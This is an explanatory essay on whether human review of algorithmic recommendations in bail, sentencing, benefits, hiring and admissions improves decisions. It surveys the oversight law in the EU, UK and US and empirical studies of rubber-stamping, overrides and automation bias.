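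Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off for diversion. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44% of the cases where it called for diversion, and one Virginia judge told researchers that relying on such recommendations was like going to a psychic.

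Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible and ineligible cases before and after the formula came into use. They found no drop in the overall use of jail and prison, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards the young. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only 9. Yet judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and the same guideline sentence. (Most cases ended in guilty pleas, so some of this leniency came from prosecutors.)

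The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), uses simulations to estimate what would have happened if judges had followed the formula strictly. Fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young defendants would have received longer sentences. The estimated fall in incarceration depends heavily on how strict adherence is defined. In the online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) try several definitions, and the change in the incarceration rate ranges from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 5. The largest fall comes from assuming that no low-risk defendant serves any time.

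The formula also predicted reoffending poorly. It scored 0.579 on the same accuracy scale as the federal tool. Stevenson and Doleac's machine-learning model, which used more data about each defendant, scored only 0.591. A judge who always followed either one would still have imprisoned many people who would not have reoffended.

### Whether mercy counts as error

A judge may know that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is the wrong sentence. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less culpable. *Assessing Risk* describes an influential theory by the legal scholar Norval Morris, in which what a person deserves sets the upper limit of the punishment and the risk of reoffending can matter only below that limit. A study that evaluates judges only by reoffending would count this leniency as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac accept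 this and think earlier research may have overestimated how often judges predict badly.

The objection is much weaker in Dakar, because the law required officials to estimate market value and the assessors estimated that value independently. Officials did have their own ideas about fairness. When the researchers said that the owner of a pictured property was retired, officials valued it 31% lower, and 42% of them disagreed that it was fair for retired owners to pay the tax. But an owner's bill should not depend on whether the visiting official feels sorry for pensioners. Sympathy for pensioners also cannot explain why officials undervalued the most expensive properties so badly.

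Mercy cannot explain the federal supervision results either, since almost every override there was harsher than the formula. Officers did make some of these overrides for another purpose, raising a person's supervision level when conditions such as location monitoring meant more work. The objection that overrides serve other purposes applies more strongly to the hiring study, since a manager may reasonably prefer someone who is good with customers to someone who will stay longer.

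Bail judges are legally required to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, so mercy should not explain the poor overrides that Angelova and colleagues found. But Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions too.

Even when mercy is lawful, judges may grant it unfairly. The online appendix compares Virginia defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. Those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants, and Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others. Both differences came from the same discretion, and few people would defend the second. Albright found a related problem in bail. Judges differed in how closely they followed lenient recommendations, and those recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

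Supporters of strict adherence can answer that lawmakers should write leniency into the rule. Virginia could have given fewer points for youth or set a more generous cut-off for defendants under 23. Every young defendant would then have benefited, whichever judge heard the case, and the public could have debated whether that justified the extra crime. This is a good answer when lawmakers can state the reason for leniency in advance. It does not help a defendant whose reason nobody foresaw, so most versions of this position allow a few narrow exceptions.

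The order of the reforms matters too. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 simulation suggests that if Virginia had bound its judges to the formula before changing how it treated youth, the incarceration rate for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. With judges free to depart from the formula, the relative rise was 4 points.

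## The case that human review often protects no one

Sceptics of human review think that in many offices the reviewer makes almost no difference, whereas supporters of broad discretion and supporters of strict adherence both expect her to make one, for better or worse. If she only rubber-stamps the recommendation, a claimant wrongly refused an advance is no better off than if the software had decided alone. The criticism matters because lawmakers rely heavily on the reviewer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes meaningful human involvement as a primary safeguard for AI-assisted decisions in both British and international frameworks.

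### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The GDPR does not define "solely", but under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, a reviewer counts only if she considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, so a bank cannot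 avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk sign the refusal.

The EU's AI Act also regulates how companies build these systems. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Reviewers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses this provision. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

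Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, credit and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

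Britain inherited Article 22 and has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and generally allow such decisions with safeguards, whereas Article 22 banned them with exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes significant decisions automatically must tell people about them, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

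The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what "meaningful" means. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision while she can still change it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
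- take into account the data behind the decision.

She should do this for every person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement.

The United States has no general law of this kind. For federal agencies, the White House budget office's Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including an impact assessment, staff training and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these safeguards. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), a system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. An agency can therefore argue that a system is not high-impact because its staff decide mainly on other grounds.

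None of these rules requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of the model's errors. The ICO's criteria mostly concern the reviewer's training, authority and attention. An office whose well-trained officers read every file could meet nearly all of these criteria and still approve almost every mistake.

### Green's argument

The American scholar Ben Green set out the sceptical position in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

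Policymakers who write such rules accept a model they know will make mistakes, on the condition that an official can stop the bad recommendations. This makes sense only if officials can recognise bad recommendations, and Green concluded from a review of the research that they generally cannot. People accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, sometimes in ways that add to discrimination. He also doubted that requiring "meaningful" involvement would fix this, because the usual remedies, such as explaining the model's reasoning, do not reliably help people spot errors. In the research that Sargeant and colleagues reviewed four years later, explanations tended to make people accept a recommendation more often, whether or not it was correct.

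Green argues that if reviewers cannot do the job, requiring them to do it causes two further problems. First, it makes flawed models acceptable. An agency that could not defend letting software refuse benefits can more easily defend software that "assists" an officer, even if almost the same people are refused.

The second is that it shifts blame. Suppose a benefits officer has 200 flagged requests to review this month and wrongly refuses the claimant in the hostel. Officially, the decision was hers. The managers who chose the model and set her workload can say that a trained officer reviewed the case, and so can the model's supplier. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human does not inherently improve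 outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

Green would require an agency to justify using a model before it starts. The agency would have to show that a model is appropriate for this kind of decision at all, and that its proposed form of oversight works, for example through an experiment in which officers review the model's recommendations and researchers count the errors they catch. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could not start without democratic approval. If the agency could not show that its officers catch errors, it would need a model that is good enough without their review, or it could not use one.

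Green's case against current policies depends on comparing them with what would happen without them, which is hard to do. If the law stopped requiring a human, some agencies would automate the decision completely, and nobody would phone the claimant in the hostel. Advance approval can't find every fault either. A test on historical data could easily have missed the input fault in Allegheny County, where call workers prevented some of the harm. These problems don't defeat Green's alternative, because he objects to relying on reviewers without testing them, not to having them. Allegheny County could have cited its call workers as evidence that its form of oversight worked at least partly.

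### Do reviewers rubber-stamp?

The best-known evidence of rubber-stamping comes from Poland. From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A points formula, not machine learning, computed the profile from a person's details and questionnaire answers. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

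At that rate, clerks cannot have corrected many mistakes. If the formula put 10% of people in the wrong profile, at least nine in ten of those mistakes survived, even if every change the clerks made was right. But nobody knows how often the formula was wrong, and there was no agreed way to determine anyone's correct profile. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set the rules for profiling by statute. A court ruling therefore ended the profiling, rather than the clerks' reviews, though the ruling had little to do with accuracy.

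Experiments can test reviewers on cases where the right answer is known. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the exercise deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the correct mark, a distance they call the grading fairness gap.

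The AI label made the gap 22% larger when the 5 was too harsh, but made no detectable difference when the 5 was too generous. It therefore weakened review for the errors that harm the student, which are the ones review is supposed to prevent.

The effect is fairly small, however. The 22% is a regression estimate of 0.3 marks, while the plain averages differed by 14%, at 1.39 marks under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label. More worryingly, teachers left about half of the three-mark error in place whoever they thought had made it. Much of the problem seems to come from reviewing somebody else's answer, and a second human marker would not avoid that. The teachers also had little reason to take care, since there was no real student and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

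Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' beliefs about the AI system's ability and responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers, on average, rated the algorithm less favourably than the human colleague.

Effort could partly explain why reviewers in real offices miss errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect, and participants who were already sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones. An officer who must justify each override in writing faces a similar burden, and speed targets can increase it.

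Reviewers may be especially likely to miss a model's worst errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

### Many overrides, little protection

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that rubber-stamping is not the only problem with human review, and that more overrides would not solve it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. In it, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train machine-learning models that predicted who would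 do well.

In 2023, 1,411 hiring and lending professionals saw these people in pairs, as job or loan applicants, and chose one from each pair. They earned money if a chosen applicant performed well. About a third chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

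These reviewers did not rubber-stamp the model's recommendations. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Yet they followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one, and its recommendations affected whom they chose. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. Those with the generic model disfavoured women and Italians, while those with the fair model treated men and women about equally.

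The professionals could reject recommendations and did so freely, but they didn't single out the discriminatory ones. Their own preferences also affected their choices, with or without a model. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the research for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

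The experiment may be unusually hard on reviewers because the generic model was more accurate than the fair one (about 91% against 85% in tests on the training data). Professionals who wanted to earn more therefore had some reason to follow the generic model. But employers and lenders have the same incentive, so the experiment is a reasonable test of whether reviewers will protect applicants at their organisation's expense.

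### Admissions officers who ignored the difference

The most direct field test counts against the sceptics. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university that used machine learning to score applicants from 1 to 10 on their chances of admission. They built two models the same way but on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate overall, but their scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which score to show admissions officers, who did not know which model had produced it.

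Admission rates differed by only 0.42 percentage points between applicants whose officers saw the higher of their two scores and those whose officers saw the lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger disagreements between the models had no consistent effect either. If officers had simply followed the score, they would have admitted applicants more often when they saw the higher one.

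This result doesn't rule out a substantial effect. Only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed got in, so an increase of one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, would raise someone's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment also can't distinguish officers who weighed the score sensibly from officers who ignored it. Admission rates did rise with the score shown, but they would do so even if the officers never looked at it, because the models predicted what officers usually decide. Both kinds of officer would protect applicants from an arbitrary difference between models, but those who ignored the score would also miss any useful information in it.

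The officers' task was also easier than the one in Green's policies. The score only helped them decide which files to read first, so they had no admit-or-reject recommendation to overturn. They made their own decisions from essays, recommendation letters and school records, some of which the models had not used. Allegheny's call workers also had evidence beyond the score. The sceptics are more likely to be right about a reviewer who sees little beyond the model's answer or has no time to look at anything else.

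### When a reviewer exempts the model from scrutiny

Green's claim that human review legitimises flawed systems is harder to test than his claim about reviewers' abilities, but a 2026 dispute over the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shows how it could happen. Memorandum M-25-21 presumes that certain kinds of AI are high-impact. Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, reports that DHS classified several such tools as not high-impact because it did not fully rely on their output when it acted. This classification exempted the tools from the memorandum's safeguards.

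One of them is a surveillance tower made by the defence company Anduril. Its software detects people, vehicles and animals near the border, assesses whether a detected object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS maintains that the system "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

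DHS has a reasonable point that an alert harms nobody until an agent acts on it. An agent who looks at the image can also dismiss a false alarm, and a category that included every motion sensor would be too broad to be useful. But DHS's stated reason, that agents did not *fully* rely on the system, does not fit the memorandum's test, because a system can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one.

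Froude also argues more broadly that nobody can review an output independently once they have seen it. The admissions experiment gives some reason to doubt this, at least for experts with plenty of other evidence. But her objection to the DHS classification does not depend on that argument. Even an agent who judged every alert perfectly would not replace an assessment of how the towers affect people's privacy, or a way to appeal. Here, having a human reviewer helped an agency avoid the kind of institutional scrutiny that Green wants.

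British employers have a similar incentive, because the Article 22C safeguards do not apply to a hiring decision with meaningful human involvement. According to the legal publisher Chambers, employers can accept that a process is automated and apply the safeguards, or redesign it so that the human involvement is meaningful. Chambers also quotes the ICO's finding, based on evidence from 30 employers, that many are probably making solely automated hiring decisions. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Under the British rules, at least, an employer is not exempt from the safeguards if its reviewer only approves what the software suggests, but it is difficult to identify such reviewers.

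### When few overrides are a good sign

Defenders of human review can reply that a low override rate is what we should expect when the model is good. Two offices might each handle 1,000 recommendations and override 10, with 9 overrides correcting an error and 1 introducing an error. If the first office's model made 12 errors, 4 remain after review (12 − 9 + 1). If the second office's model made 100, 92 remain. Both offices have an override rate of 1%, but the first caught three-quarters of its model's errors and the second caught 9%.

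To judge its reviewers, an office needs to know what share of the AI's wrong recommendations they override and what share of its right ones. If the two shares are about equal, the reviewers are not telling good recommendations from bad, however many they reject. An ordinary record of overrides doesn't include either share, because nobody has checked whether the recommendations that reviewers accepted were right.

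An office can start by having some officers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation. If they disagree with the model in 15% of cases, while colleagues who see the recommendation override only 1%, the recommendation is changing many decisions. Those changes may be improvements, since the officers in Dakar would have valued property better if they had copied the formula. To find out whether they are, the office has to establish the right answer in the disputed cases, either from later outcomes or by giving the cases to experienced staff with more time and information. Refusals need the second method because of the selective labels problem.

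Lee and colleagues showed different reviewers different scores, which tests whether decisions follow the score but not whether they are right. This method treats applicants fairly if the two models producing the scores are equally good. An office can learn more by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong, provided it corrects any that reviewers accept before they affect anyone. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real ones, and reviewers must not be able to recognise them as tests.

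Without such data, comparisons with other offices offer some guidance. American probation officers and Virginia judges overrode their formulas at least ten times as often as Polish clerks did, so the low Polish rate seems to reflect how the clerks worked more than the quality of their formula. But the American decisions were very different from the Polish ones, and many of the American overrides were mistakes.

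Checking a random sample takes a lot of work when a model is very accurate. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, 200 rechecked cases will contain about two errors, which is too few to judge anyone's ability to catch them. The office could plant 50 errors in an afternoon, but it would have to recheck about 5,000 cases to find that many in a random sample.

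## Does the person overruling know something the model does not?

Everyone in this debate accepts correcting a forecast for Professor Glotz's broken leg, but they disagree about how often someone who overrules a model has a fact like that, and whether she can tell it from a fact that only feels important.

Much of the best evidence comes from American bail hearings, where researchers know what judges are supposed to predict and some courts assign cases almost at random.

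### Why raw outcomes mislead

Worse outcomes after overrides do not by themselves show that the person overruling lacked useful knowledge. In the bail data that Angelova and colleagues studied, people released against a recommendation to detain committed misconduct 14.8 percentage points more often than people released in line with a recommendation. But the formula had rated the first group as riskier to begin with, so they would probably have done worse even if the judges had picked out the safest people among them.

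An override can also change the outcome researchers use to evaluate it, as in the federal supervision study. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose risk scores were next to a boundary between supervision levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than the score recommended, the three-year rearrest rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than when they followed the score. More lenient overrides made no clear difference.

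Assamidanov and Powell think the officers were good at identifying who would benefit from stricter supervision. But strict supervision might prevent crime whoever receives it. The officers might also have chosen people who were less dangerous than their scores suggested, in which case the overrides would look successful even though they were mistakes. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because it compares people who had an override with people who did not, and officers did not assign overrides at random.

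Comparing judges by the misconduct rates of the defendants they release is also misleading. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. Judge A releases 900, and 99 of them (11%) miss a court date or commit a new offence. Judge B releases 700, and 70 of them (10%) do. B's rate is lower, but she also detains three times as many people, which should make the group she releases safer.

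A fairer test compares each judge with the formula at the same release rate. If the 900 defendants with the lowest scores would have had a misconduct rate of 12%, Judge A's rate of 11% was one percentage point better than the formula's. If the 700 with the lowest scores would have had a rate of 8%, Judge B's rate of 10% was two points worse. Judge A would then be better at choosing whom to release, despite having the higher misconduct rate.

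### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

The judges will have detained some of those 700 low-scoring defendants, and nobody can observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues solve this selective labels problem by using the near-random assignment of cases. Judges on comparable shifts get similar defendants, but some release more of them than others.

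Suppose we look only at defendants whose scores would put them among the 700. One judge released 80% of hers, and 6% of those released committed misconduct. A second released 90%, with a misconduct rate of 7%, and a third released 95%, with a rate of 7.5%. A straight line through these points reaches 8% at a release rate of 100%, so 8% is the estimated misconduct rate if the court released everyone in the group.

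The researchers repeat this for many score cut-offs, which gives them the formula's estimated misconduct rate at each release rate. They then calculate, for each judge j:

Δ = M(j) − M(formula at j's release rate)

Here M is the misconduct rate among released defendants. A positive Δ means that the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate.

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The formula added up points for things like age, past arrests and current charges, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

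Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, which the researchers estimate is about 300 extra offences a year. After the researchers adjusted for chance variation, 90% of judges did worse than the formula and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random. These figures come from the 2023 working paper, and Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

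The 90% figure is robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made extreme assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the formula. The result was similar for missed court dates, new offences and violent offences considered separately. A machine-learning model with the same inputs did slightly better than the formula, and 95% of judges did worse than the model.

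The comparison with random release is much less certain because it relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone. The rate among the 83% whom judges did release was 15.9%, so by our arithmetic only about 9% of the detained defendants would have done so. That would mean the detained defendants were safer, on average, than those released. But if the overall rate were 16.7%, at the edge of the margin of error, the rate for detained defendants would be about 21%, and the judges as a group would have done better than random release.

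Cash bail could help explain this strange result. The study counts defendants as detained if they stayed in jail because they could not pay. When a judge sets bail without knowing what a defendant can afford, the defendant's money partly determines whether they go home. Some of what the study measures as poor prediction may therefore be an effect of cash bail itself.

### What the better judges did differently

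To see what distinguished good judges, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. The better group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the formula was below 90%, so it is broader than the 10% who beat the formula. On average, this group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the formula's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

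The two groups overrode the formula about equally often, so, unlike in the hiring study, a high override rate was not a sign of poor judgment. They also overrode it at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, gender, race and political party did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

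The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions, using only the facts available to the formula. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the formula. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, which suggests they were using relevant facts that the formula left out. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so departing from their usual pattern made their decisions less accurate.

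*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a similar result from an earlier bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. A model that predicted the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk people accused of minor offences, and treated low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

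In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. The weaker judges were more willing to release people with aggravating factors noted in the file, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting cash bail, and less on race.

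Many of these facts were known only to the judges because the formula did not use them. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Much of what the better judges used was therefore already written down, and a court could add it to the formula. This weakens the study as an argument for discretion, since the court might get much of the benefit without letting judges override the formula.

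The better judges also seemed to react less to shocking cases. Judges sometimes handled the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. In the four shifts after handling such a case, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate showed no detectable change. The estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the groups is only suggestive.

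The reaction among judges as a whole was clearer. Their release rate fell by 5.4 points, mostly because they detained more people whom the formula recommended releasing, and misconduct did not detectably fall. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white defendants. A judge learns nothing about the next defendant from seeing an earlier release go terribly wrong, though she may feel that she has.

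Better prediction may explain only part of the more successful judges' results. These judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment, or supervision before trial. If those conditions prevent misconduct, the defendants they released would behave better even if the judges were no better at predicting. Matching someone to the right treatment still takes knowledge that the formula lacked, but it is a different skill from knowing whom to release.

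### A trial where the formula did worse

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a much more favourable picture of human judgment. For two and a half years, the court received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on their age and criminal history, for only half of those eligible (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Further rules turn these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying.

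*Does AI help humans make better decisions* analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial. It treats two decisions as errors: demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct. Nobody can observe the first error directly, but random assignment makes it possible to measure how the PSA affected its frequency.

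Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 people, of whom 750 would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge gives signature bonds to 590 of those 750 without the PSA and to 600 with it. We cannot identify the remaining 160 people in the first half or 150 in the second, but because the two halves started out alike, we know the PSA spared ten people an unnecessary demand for cash.

In the real trial, seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but had no detectable effect on either kind of error. There was also no evidence that the judge became better at choosing which recommendations to override.

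The researchers also asked what would have happened if the PSA had made the decisions alone. No case in the trial was decided that way, so they could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even so, the PSA would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. There was no clear difference in the number of people wrongly given signature bonds.

Whether the judge was better overall therefore depends on how bad each error is. With new crimes as the outcome, the judge was clearly better if one unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new crime. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, the data did not show whether the judge or the PSA was better.

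The longer version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions* also reports a test of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it 12 facts about each person and asked it to choose. It was harsher than the real judge and made more errors. Llama 3 had only those facts to work from and no local outcomes to learn from, and current models are much more capable, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

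The analysis uses interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarised the final report for the county, but the 2025 journal article still relies on the interim data.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably the cut-off. In the half of the Wisconsin trial without the PSA, the judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases, whereas the PSA would have recommended it in more than 36%. A formula that recommends cash bail that much more often will usually make more unnecessary recommendations, even if it ranks people by risk as well as the judge does. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by comparing judges with a formula at the same release rate.

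The Wisconsin result is therefore a good reason not to set bail by the PSA's recommendations as they stand, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge knew something that wasn't in the formula. The county might have got most of the same benefit by raising the score at which the formula recommends cash bail.

The trial's result may also depend on who made the decisions, if there was only one decision-maker or a few. The trial analysis refers to "the same human judge" deciding with and without the PSA, while Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refers to court commissioners in the plural. In the mid-Atlantic city, a researcher who picked one judge at random would have had about a one in ten chance of finding someone who beat the formula.

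The Wisconsin hearings may also have given officials more information that was unavailable to the model. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing where the prosecution asked for $300 in cash and a public defender argued for a signature bond. The official called it a close call and followed the PSA's recommendation to grant the signature bond. In the mid-Atlantic city, prosecutors almost never attended hearings and public defenders said little.

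The formulas also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own and updated it several times using data on local defendants, whereas the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures designed the PSA for use in many places. A local official may find it easier to improve on a formula that was not built for local conditions.

The choice of outcome probably explains less. The main Wisconsin results concern new crimes, while Angelova and colleagues combine new offences with missed court dates, but they found much the same pattern for each. But the studies looked at slightly different decisions. Someone in Wisconsin who paid cash bail could go home, and the trial still counted the decision as cash bail, whereas the mid-Atlantic study counted such a person as released.

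Other work suggests that the 90% figure may not apply everywhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the data from Kleinberg's study with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide where judges made such mistakes improved decisions. Whether replacing every decision was an improvement depended on how policymakers weighed crime against detention. The 20% is a minimum and measures something different from the 90%, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

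### Detecting knowledge in a person who does worse overall

A person can know something valuable that a model lacks and still be less accurate overall, because she may use that fact well but misjudge several others. Comparing her overall accuracy with the model's would therefore not show whether she has such knowledge.

Rohan Alur, Manish Raghavan, Devavrat Shah and colleagues proposed a test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) for whether an expert is using information missing from the recorded data. The test starts from the assumption that, among cases with the same recorded data, the expert's judgments do not help predict the outcome. Strong evidence against that assumption means the expert is using such information.

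Suppose a hospital has 100 pairs of patients with matching records. In each pair, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two turned out to need treatment. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the record, she would have admitted the patient who needed it in about 50 pairs. If she did so in 70, luck is very unlikely to explain it. The actual test works with more varied data. It repeatedly swaps the expert's judgments within pairs and counts how often the shuffled judgments do as well as the real ones.

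The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The doctors' decisions contained information that a standard risk score did not have, although the score was arguably more accurate overall. Replacing the doctors with the score would have lost that information, but letting them overrule it freely could have made decisions worse, so the hospital might do better to use the doctor's opinion as another input to the prediction.

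The test needs pairs of cases with very similar records, which are hard to find when the records are detailed. It also needs outcomes that can be observed whatever the expert decides, so it would not work directly on bail, where no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

### Combining two opinions badly

Even useful private information may not improve decisions if people combine it badly with the model's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI prediction and whether they saw contextual information, such as the patient's clinical history. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, AI predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when radiologists also had the contextual information.

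Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. The radiologists also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

The second mistake can matter a lot. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the AI system flags the same shadow and she counts that as fresh evidence, she multiplies by four again and reaches 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the flag is based only on what she already saw, the probability should stay near 31%.

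Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI system alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI. This is a serious problem for the usual form of oversight, in which a person sees every recommendation and decides whether to accept it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found a similar problem across many other tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI. An office that checks only whether AI helps its staff could therefore miss cases where the AI would do better alone.

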